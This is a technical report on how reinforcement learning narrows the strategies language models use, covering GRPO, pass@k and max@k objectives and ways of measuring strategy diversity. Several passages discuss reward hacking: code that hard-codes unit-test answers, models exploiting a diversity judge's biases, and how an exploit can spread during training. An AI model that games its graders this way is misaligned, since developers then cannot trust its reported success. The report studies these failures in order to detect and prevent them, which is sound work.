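# Diversity-preserving objectives for reinforcement learning of language models

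## How reinforcement learning narrows what a language model does

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with unit tests. These runs have grown large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, describes four weeks of training in which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks.

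RL tends to narrow the range of approaches a model uses. Before RL, a model may solve a kind of problem in several ways. Afterwards it may use one of them nearly every time, even though the others would have earned the same reward. Diversity-preserving objectives change the reward, or the training update computed from it, and are meant to keep several approaches in use. This matters for capability because a model with several approaches has more chances to solve a hard problem. It also matters for safety because automatic graders have loopholes, and if the one remaining approach exploits a loophole, the model has mostly learned to cheat.

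### One training step

RL treats the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. During training, the model generates a group of, say, ten complete responses, called rollouts. A verifier, here a set of unit tests, gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

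Suppose three rollouts add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, two use the formula n(n + 1)/2, and five fail because of a mistake. The loop and the formula are strategies, meaning recognisably distinct ways of answering. Many responses can share a strategy while differing in variable names, comments and wording. The three loop rollouts and two formula rollouts earn a reward, and are called accepted responses.

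The standard recipe for turning these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The method it replaced needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's own mean as the yardstick and gives every rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

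In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. For every rollout, training computes the gradient of its log-probability (the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that response more likely), multiplies it by the advantage, and adds up the results. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any token's probability within one batch. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before RL. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

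*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the many named variants of GRPO as GRPO with one or two parts exchanged. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), which would make the advantages in the example +0.5 and −0.5. DAPO keeps only groups that contain both accepted and failed rollouts, because when every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The KL penalty is also optional, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe that starts RL with mathematics, omits it to encourage exploration. In all these versions, each of the three loops and two formulas still gets the same advantage.

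### Success, spread and cheating

Pass@1, the ordinary success rate, is the probability that a single sampled response is accepted. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is accepted. If each response to a prompt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When rewards are graded rather than 0 or 1, the counterpart is max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses.

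RL often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts its analysis from this pattern. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%. If training leaves it always solving one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@10 falls to 50% because repeated attempts no longer help.

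Diversity collapse occurs when, during training, a model loses strategies that would still have earned reward. The loss may not affect the model's answers to the prompt where it happens. For example, a model that can sum the integers from 1 to n with either a loop or a formula still returns the right sum if it loses the loop. The loss matters when a later prompt asks for the sum of the primes up to n, which a loop can compute but the formula can't.

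Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Developers usually track entropy over the next token, which can stay high even when the model follows only one strategy. In Reflection AI's run, the surprise of the sampled tokens, which is closely related to entropy, rose slightly in the model's reasoning, from 0.63 to 0.69 nats, but fell from 0.25 to 0.06 nats in its final answers. A single entropy curve would not have shown this difference. The mix of tasks changed five times during the run, so RL updates alone may not explain either change.

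An exploit is a way of getting responses accepted without doing the intended task. For the summing function, a response might store the right answer to each unit test and return it. Reflection AI lists such hard-coded outputs among the dangers of grading code automatically, along with edited tests and weaknesses in the software that runs them. It used a second model to inspect accepted rollouts and remove the correctness reward from those the model flagged. The developers had to update that model's instructions during the run as new exploits appeared. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that use an exploit.

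### Why equally rewarded strategies drift apart

The loop and the formula earn the same reward. More generally, Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that puts all its probability on accepted responses achieves the maximum expected reward, however it divides that probability among them. Even so, the ratio of the loop to the formula does not stay at three to two as the mistakes disappear.

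The research group Geodesic shows why with a toy model small enough to work by hand. Each strategy has one adjustable number, its logit, and the policy is a softmax of the logits: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a logit is then

change in logit = probability × advantage

where the advantage is the strategy's reward minus the policy's current average. The probability enters because a likelier strategy turns up in more rollouts. Each loop in the group of ten pushes as hard as each formula, but there are three loops and two formulas. With a learning rate of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, one step looks like this:

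| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.30 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.15 | 0.363 |
| Formula | 0.20 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.10 | 0.230 |
| Mistake | 0.50 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.406 |

Both accepted strategies become more common, but the ratio of loop to formula rises from 1.5 to about 1.58.

Geodesic also proves that the ratio keeps rising when the steps are very small. The ratio's logarithm grows at a rate equal to the shared advantage times the difference between the two probabilities. The advantage is positive as long as the policy makes any mistakes. The difference is positive because the loop started out more probable, and the rising ratio keeps it more probable.

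How much diversity is lost depends on how far training goes. If r is the ratio of loop to formula, the equations imply that (r − 1)³(r + 1)/r² is proportional to the odds of success. From the starting point in the table, r is about 2.25 when the policy succeeds 90% of the time, 4.8 at 99% and 12.8 at 99.9%. Most of the narrowing therefore happens after the task is nearly solved, as training removes the last few failures. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but, with large groups, not the path the policy takes. Lochab and colleagues cite separate work on language models that also found that easy prompts, which have high success rates, drive the strongest concentration.

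Selection for reward does not necessarily crowd out equally rewarded strategies. In replicator dynamics, a standard model of competing strategies in evolutionary game theory, each strategy's probability grows by its probability times its advantage. The softmax policy applies that product to the logit instead. Under the replicator rule, the loop and the formula grow by the same percentage because they are equally rewarded, so their ratio stays at 1.5. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) gives the ratio of any two strategies at time t as their starting ratio times e^(difference in reward × t), which is constant when the rewards are equal.

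*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the contrast to an extra factor of the action's probability in the softmax update and introduces an algorithm that removes it. The factor also slows recovery. In one test, an opponent changed its play 40% of the way through a repeated game, and the softmax learner adapted slowly because it now rarely chose the better action. Similarly, an honest strategy could have become rare by the time developers close a loophole halfway through a training run, and the model could then be slow to adopt it.

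*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing the factor makes updates noisier when training works from samples, because the replicator-style update has to correct for how likely each sampled action was. When an action with a probability of 1% is sampled, its contribution is multiplied by 100. Language models add another difficulty, because the model gives the probability of an exact wording, not of a strategy.

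Reflection AI has applied nearly the same arithmetic to real runs. In its equation, a behaviour gains log-weight in each batch in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. After the company fitted a single constant on one run, the version of the equation for total reward predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that the toy model has the right general form, but the runs did not measure drift between equally good behaviours, so they provide no direct evidence of it.

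The company also concluded that behaviours that earn no more reward than the alternatives stay at their starting frequency, which seems to contradict the drift. The two results are consistent if the alternatives include failed responses. The loop earns no more reward than the formula, but it earns much more than everything else the policy does, on average. A style of commenting, for example, that is equally common in accepted and failed responses has no such advantage, so its frequency should not change.

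Chance can also narrow the policy. A policy that uses the loop 30% of the time and the formula 20% will sometimes produce a group with more formulas than loops, and the update reinforces what was in the group. Lochab and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with twenty possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three started out equally likely, GRPO still concentrated on one of them in all five runs. It concentrated on the same output in three runs and on each of the other two once. When one output started even slightly more likely than the others, it ended up the most likely every time. Geodesic found the same sensitivity to early samples in its own simulations, and larger groups and smaller steps reduced it.

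Small groups also lose rare strategies. A strategy that the policy uses 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 47% chance in a group of 64. When it is absent, it gets no direct update, while the accepted strategies that did appear become more likely relative to it. Lochab and colleagues call the resulting collapse irreversible, which is probably too strong for a language model, because its strategies share parameters and training on one prompt can revive a strategy that had almost disappeared on another. Geodesic notes that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

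When several answers earn equal reward, the softmax parameterisation and sampling noise lead the model to concentrate on fewer of them. The reward does not cause this narrowing, so a different objective could preserve the balance of probability between those answers without giving up any reward.

### When one of the equals is an exploit

Suppose the formula is replaced by a function that stores the answers to the unit tests. The verifier accepts this exploit as it does the loop, so the arithmetic is unchanged. The exploit's share of accepted solutions starts at 40% and falls to about 17% by the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time. If the starting probabilities are swapped, so that the exploit has 0.3 and the loop 0.2, that share rises from 60% to about 83%. When rewards are equal, the solution that was more common at the start of RL has the advantage, though chance can reverse this in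 small groups. Many exploits have a greater advantage because they also work on tasks the model cannot yet solve honestly, where the reward favours them too.

An objective that held the two strategies at equal shares would have prevented the bad outcome, but it would also have prevented the good one, because preserving every rewarded strategy includes preserving a rewarded exploit. When one of the rewarded strategies is an exploit, it is unclear whether preserving the others limits the exploit or only ensures that it persists.

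## Checking whether distinct strategies survive training

To find out whether training has removed a strategy, a developer needs a record of what the model did before training. The developer sets aside some prompts that training will never use, samples several hundred responses to each from the starting model, and saves them. Sampling responses to the same prompts again at checkpoints during the run shows what has changed. Success rates don't show which strategies the model used, though they are the easiest to compare.

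### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k responses and see whether the verifier accepts any of them. For a single problem this gives either 0 or 1, which is very noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, used a better method. They drew a larger number of responses, n, and counted the accepted ones, c. They then worked out how often a random choice of k of those n responses would contain only failures. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k responses from n, and C(n − c, k) of them leave out every accepted response, so the estimate is:

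pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose the verifier accepts 2 of 8 responses and k is 4. Of the 70 ways to choose four responses, 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.786.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. If the true success rate is p, all four responses in any given set fail with probability (1 − p)^4. The estimator averages over all 70 sets, and the overlap between sets doesn't change the expected value. The simpler method of putting the observed success rate, 2/8, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.684. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k.

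Pass@k has to be estimated for each problem and then averaged, because the average success rate doesn't show how success is spread across problems. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, can also vary with k. For one Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one model for reasons unrelated to its strategies.

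### Why the curves cross

Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 0.5. A second model solves every problem a quarter of the time, so its pass@1 is 0.25, but its pass@16 is 0.99. The second model is behind at two attempts (0.44) and ahead at three (0.58). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the falls in pass@k after RL as a shift from the second pattern towards the first, in which the model approaches certain success on some problems and becomes less likely to solve others.

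Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, works out when a crossing must happen. In Liu's model, the policy is a mixture of strategies shared across prompts, and training moves probability between them. Suppose there are four prompts, and one strategy solves only the first three while another solves only the fourth. A policy that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass@16 of almost 1. Using the first strategy 90% of the time and the second 10% raises pass@1 to 0.70 but lowers pass@16 to 0.95.

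Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some prompts, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. If the success rate falls on the hardest prompts, the pass@k curves from before and after training must cross. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, concentrating on it doesn't lower the success rate on any prompt. So the paper's subtitle, that every pass@1 gain lowers pass@k, is too strong as a general claim. Liu's model also leaves out the possibility that training makes a strategy itself more reliable.

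### Trained models against their base models

*DeepSeekMath* had already noticed that RL helps less at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the pattern much more widely, across several model families and in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models (the same models before RL) caught up and overtook them as k grew. One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on competition mathematics. On held-out problems it scored:

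| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. In a separate test, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, a US mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind accepted answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's advantage.

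"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that current RL methods make a model's existing solutions more frequent but don't add new ones. With repeated sampling, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the "new" problems occasionally, since a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But when they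 updated the model only on problems with no accepted response among eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve, and that the choice of training problems matters.

The length of training also matters. Continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 across two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

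The loss isn't inevitable. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families. Its method adds guidance from a teacher model on problems near or beyond the base model's limit, so the result doesn't show what RL can do alone.

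When a loop and a formula both solve a prompt, pass@k can't detect that the model has lost one of them. It also counts exploits as successes, so a model that has learned to store the answers to unit tests could have a perfect curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version that also requires the written reasoning to be correct. This excludes lucky guesses and could exclude some exploits, but it depends on a reliable judge of reasoning. Counting exploits as successes matters even more when developers use pass@k as the training reward, because the model then learns from them.

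### Entropy, answers and wording

Entropy takes almost no extra compute to track because training already computes the token probabilities. However, it can fall when the policy makes fewer mistakes as well as when it loses strategies. For example, the policy that uses a loop 30% of the time, uses a formula 20% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake has an entropy of 1.03 nats over those three outcomes. If training removes every mistake and keeps the ratio of loops to formulas at three to two, entropy falls to 0.67 nats even though the policy still uses both strategies.

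High entropy can also hide a loss of diversity, because failed responses can keep entropy high while successful ones become less varied. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found higher token entropy in failed responses than in accepted ones. It also estimated that the range of correct solution types had shrunk in every trained model it could assess. Entropy is therefore more useful when developers compute it separately for accepted and failed responses.

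*DyJR* (2026) points out that token entropy doesn't distinguish a different line of reasoning from a different choice of words. Restoring entropy also doesn't necessarily restore what training removed. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each problem (large k).

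Counting distinct final answers also takes little compute, but it is a poor measure of strategy diversity when a problem has only one right answer. All accepted responses then share that answer, so the count mostly measures how many different wrong answers the model gives, and it should fall as the model improves. The count is more informative when many answers are acceptable, such as when a prompt asks for any counterexample to a claim.

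Other measures compare the text of whole responses. Some count shared words, and others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that conventional metrics gave higher diversity scores to pairs of solutions that used the same mathematical approach than to pairs that used different ones. Training often made the wording more varied while the model used fewer approaches, so these scores can rise even as the model loses strategies.

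Two studies outside mathematical reasoning found a similar gap. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) fine-tuned models to produce more varied teaching material. Word overlap fell by 12.6% and embedding similarity by 20.6%, but 96% of the mathematics problems still asked the student to compute or construct something. The other seven task types made up the remaining 4%. In creative writing, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional development of stories and their types of opening became less varied, even when the model was trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. The preliminary diagnosis is that the models exploited preferences implicit in the training signal, which training then amplified. If that is right, preserving varied wording does not prevent a grader's implicit preferences from narrowing the range of plots.

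### Counting strategies among accepted responses

A more direct approach is to have a language model label each response with its strategy, such as "loop" or "formula", so that the developer can follow each strategy's share. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) instead gives a judge 32 responses at once and asks for scores out of ten for the diversity of their logic, formulas and overall approach. An average of those scores can show that the responses have become less diverse, but not which strategy disappeared.

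The effective number of strategies, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, is a useful summary of the shares. It is 2 for two equally common strategies, 1.92 for a split of 60% to 40%, and 1.16 for the split of 12.8 to 1 that the toy model reached at a 99.9% success rate. A plain count of strategies would miss this change because the second strategy still exists.

Labels need checking against human judgement. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) removed the final answers from correct solutions, grouped the remaining reasoning by embedding, and compared the groups with two mathematicians' judgements of whether 600 pairs used the same strategy. The mathematicians agreed well with each other, and the grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84 on separate held-out pairs. Embeddings can therefore help to find strategies if people have tested the groupings on the same kind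 of task.

A judge that measures diversity well may stop doing so once its scores are used as a reward. When *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* trained a model on a judge's diversity score, the model exploited the judge's biases instead of finding new approaches. The judge used to monitor a training run should therefore not be part of the reward.

Diversity among all responses includes differences among wrong ones, so developers should also measure it among accepted responses alone. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) shows how much this can change the result. It measured "effective diversity" by counting differences in meaning only among outputs that passed a quality test. Models tuned on preferences, especially with RL, had less varied words and sentence structures than base models but more effective diversity. This was because they produced more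 good outputs, not because their good outputs were more varied.

To separate those two causes, the developer should compare equal numbers of accepted responses. A strategy with a 1% share has an 8% chance of appearing among 8 accepted responses and a 26% chance among 30, so a more accurate model can seem more diverse simply because it has more accepted responses to count. *The Illusion of Diversity* drew eight correct solutions per method for each problem and averaged over 10,000 random draws. It had to leave out 59 of its 500 problems because one method or the other had fewer than eight correct solutions. Those are likely to be the hard problems, where losing a strategy may matter most.

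### How many samples it takes

Eight rollouts are too few to show that a rare strategy has disappeared. A strategy used in 1% of rollouts has a 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight. The chance reaches 95% at about 300 rollouts. If the 1% is a share of accepted responses and the model succeeds half the time, the developer needs about 600 rollouts.

A sample of 300 rollouts is enough to detect a strategy with a 1% share, but not to measure its decline. Such a sample contains three examples on average and quite often only one, so a fall from three to one between checkpoints is weak evidence of any change. Pooling responses from many similar prompts gives a steadier estimate of the overall share, though it can hide the fact that a strategy has disappeared from one kind of prompt.

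### Which losses call for intervention

Losing a strategy matters if the model needed it for some prompts. Liu's condition suggests checking for this by searching the starting model's saved responses for prompts that only the lost strategy solved. If another strategy does at least as well on every prompt, the loss is harmless. Losing the formula is harmless because the loop can do everything the formula does, but losing the loop matters because the formula can't add up primes.

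Developers can use the starting model's success rate to decide which prompts to check first. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that concentration is usually desirable on prompts that the model solves more than 60% of the time. On prompts that it solves less than about 0.2% of the time, there are few solutions to lose. The vulnerable prompts have success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, where repeated sampling finds solutions but small training groups often contain none. These cutoffs are only conventions. Developers should sort the prompts with one batch of samples and measure success with another, or prompts with high success rates by chance in the first batch will seem to decline.

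| What changes during the run | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls, but pass@k and the shares of accepted strategies hold steady | Training is removing mistakes | Continue |
| Pass@1 has levelled off and pass@256 is falling | Further training mostly narrows the policy | Stop, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Pass@k holds steady, but one strategy is taking over | Equally rewarded strategies are drifting apart, or an exploit is spreading | Read accepted responses and test prompts that need the other strategies |
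| Pass@k jumps at every k while strategies narrow | The model has found a much better method or an exploit | Inspect accepted responses before continuing |

In the last two cases, the developer can't use success rates to tell an exploit from a legitimate strategy. The labels need a separate category for exploits so that the developer can track how common they are. If an exploit disappears during training, the developer should not try to preserve it, even though every diversity measure will show a loss.

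## Rewarding a group of attempts: pass@k and max@k

Ordinary RL rewards each response on its own, which trains the model for pass@1. Developers can instead train for pass@k by rewarding a set of k responses whenever at least one of them passes. Max@k extends this to graded rewards by giving the set the score of its best member.

Rewarding attempts as a group is meant to keep several strategies in use, since k different attempts should succeed more often than k near-copies. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, argue that a "smart" policy would spread its k attempts over different regions of the solution space. The argument is right for strategies that succeed on different prompts but wrong for strategies that succeed on the same prompt, and the gradient shows why.

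### The pass@k gradient

For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives:

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p

Since p is the prompt's pass@1, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). The factor (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more success changes the result. The factor k appears because any of the k attempts could be the one that succeeds.

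| Success rate on the prompt | Weight at k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 3.88 | 7.46 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 3.29 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.0000008 | almost 0 |

Pass@1 gives every prompt a weight of 1. Pass@8 raises the weight of prompts with success rates below about 26% and lowers it for the rest, so training shifts towards hard prompts and almost stops on easy ones.

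The weight is the same for every response to a given prompt, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out for several pass@k methods. If a solution using a loop, one using a formula, and an exploit all pass the tests, pass@k favors none of them over the others.

In the toy model from the start of the report, pass@k training therefore moves the policy along the same path as pass@1 training, but at a different speed. The ratio of loops to formulas still reaches about 2.25 when the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and would reach 4.8 at 99%. But at k = 8 the weight at 90% is less than a millionth, so the policy almost stops changing there. Pass@k thus preserves the formula just as stopping training early on that prompt would. Updates on other prompts can still shift the ratio, because all prompts share the model's parameters.

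Pass@k favours a mixture of strategies when different prompts need different ones. In Liu's example, one strategy solves three prompts, another solves only the fourth, and the model uses the same mixture on all four. Pass@1 is highest, at 75%, when the model always uses the first strategy. Pass@2 is highest when the model uses that strategy 75% of the time, and pass@8 when it uses it 54% of the time. These two mixtures reduce pass@1 to 62.5% and 52%, respectively.

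### From a weight to a reward for each rollout

The value of p is unknown during training, so the weight has to be estimated from the group of rollouts. A simple method divides the rollouts into sets of k and gives every member of a set the set's reward. A failed response then earns a reward if it shares a set with a successful one, which *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls "hitchhiking". The problem grows with k, since larger sets are more likely to contain a success. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, the method did worse at k = 4 than at k = 2, and worse again at k = 8.

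Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average over every possible set of k rollouts instead. Their method, PKPO, samples n rollouts, counts the c accepted ones, and assigns these rewards:

- accepted rollout: k/n
- rejected rollout: (k/n) × the pass@k estimator for n − 1 rollouts, c successes and k − 1 draws

Each rollout belongs to a fraction k/n of the possible sets. A set passes if it contains any accepted rollout, so a set with a rejected rollout passes only if at least one of the other k − 1 members is accepted. The estimator gives the proportion of sets where this happens.

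In a group of eight with k = 4, each rollout can join 35 different sets of three others. If only one rollout succeeded, 15 of the 35 sets open to a rejected rollout include it, so the rejected rollout's reward is 0.5 × 15/35, or about 0.214.

| Accepted rollouts out of 8 | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
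| 3 | 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 5 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With five successes there are only three failures, so every set of four contains a success and the gap is zero. At k = 1, the gap is 0.125 however many rollouts succeed.

Failures can be rewarded because the expected update depends on the differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes the update noisier. Chen and colleagues also tested whether rewarding failures in itself caused the benefit. In ordinary pass@1 training, they flipped the rewards of 10%, 30% or 50% of the failed responses. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and more flipping did more damage.

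### Graded rewards and baselines

Max@k works on the same principle. Suppose four programs pass 90%, 60%, 50% and 20% of their unit tests, and k = 2. The best score is 0.9 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.6 in two and 0.5 in one, so the estimate of max@2 is 0.733, compared with a mean reward of 0.55. In general, PKPO sorts the n rewards and weights each one by the share of sets of k in which it is the highest.

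The remaining problem is noise, which training usually reduces by subtracting a number, called a baseline, from each rollout's reward. This doesn't bias the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout in question. The mean reward of the other rollouts meets this condition under pass@1 but not under pass@k, where the other rollouts' rewards depend on whether this one succeeded.

In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set k equal to the group size. Each rollout's advantage is the best reward in the group minus the best reward among the other k − 1 rollouts. Only the best rollout can then have a non-zero advantage, equal to the difference between its reward and the second-best. With pass/fail rewards, the model gets an update only when exactly one rollout succeeds. In a group of eight, this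 happens 39% of the time if the success rate is 12.5%, but only 7% of the time if it is 1% and 3% if it is 50%.

PKPO extends this baseline to values of k below the group size by averaging over all the sets. Walder and Karkhanis used this version in their experiments. For pass/fail rewards, it gives rejected rollouts zero and accepted rollouts k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 others would all fail. RSPO uses the same formula, although Zhang and colleagues derived it differently.

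Under this formula no advantage is ever negative. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show that this leaves avoidable noise. Their method, MaxPO, computes two averages for each rollout:

- u = the average best reward over sets of k that contain the rollout
- v = the average best reward over sets of k that leave it out

The advantage is u − v, and the advantages in every group sum to zero. With two successes out of eight and k = 4, PKPO gives 0.571 to accepted rollouts and 0 to rejected ones, before multiplying by k/n. MaxPO gives 0.429 and −0.143. The gap between accepted and rejected rollouts is the same, but with MaxPO the two positive advantages cancel the six negative ones.

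For the four programs, MaxPO at k = 2 compares with ordinary mean-centred advantages as follows:

| Share of tests passed | Reward minus group mean | MaxPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.333 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.067 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.133 |
| 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.133 |

A program that passes 20% of the tests does no worse than one that passes 50%, because the 50% program is the best of a pair only when it is paired with the 20% program. Under max@k, a policy can therefore take risks. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a reward that rises steadily up to a cliff edge and is zero beyond it. As k grows, the best policy aims closer to the edge, because one sample just short of it makes up for several that go over.

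Takashiro and colleagues prove that the advantages Chen and colleagues derived for pass/fail rewards are MaxPO's multiplied by a positive number. The main practical difference between the two methods is that Chen and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the set rewards, as GRPO does with individual rewards. This changes how much each prompt counts. With 32 rollouts and k = 8, the total size of their advantages is greatest on prompts with a 25% success rate, compared with 50% for pass@1 training.

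### What the training runs found

Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models with 16 rollouts per prompt and averaged three runs for each setting. They compared PKPO with entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for keeping the next-token distribution spread out. They tried several strengths of entropy regularisation and reported only the best. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16, in per cent, on problems the models hadn't trained on. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and these runs used its easier public problems.

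| Model and task | Trained at k = 1 | Trained at k = 8 | Entropy regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 20.9 / 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 48.5 / 58.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 35.9 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 | 63.9 / 74.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 | 4.0 / 8.9 |
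| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 | 8.0 / 14.7 |

On mathematics and coding, training at k = 8 lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. Entropy regularisation lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 much less. There was no trade-off on ARC-AGI-1, where ordinary training stalled. Over the whole run, Gemma2-9B found a correct solution to 12% of the training puzzles with ordinary training, compared with 84% at k = 8.

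The smaller differences in these results may be unreliable. For a single model, each extra attempt should add less than the one before, so going from two attempts to four can add at most twice as much as going from one to two. The Llama coding model trained at k = 1 gains 0.07 points from the second attempt and 1.77 from the next two, which is more than this limit allows. The figures may come from different checkpoints or separate batches of samples. Such a mismatch is unlikely to explain a gain of 11 points, but it could matter for a loss of 1.5.

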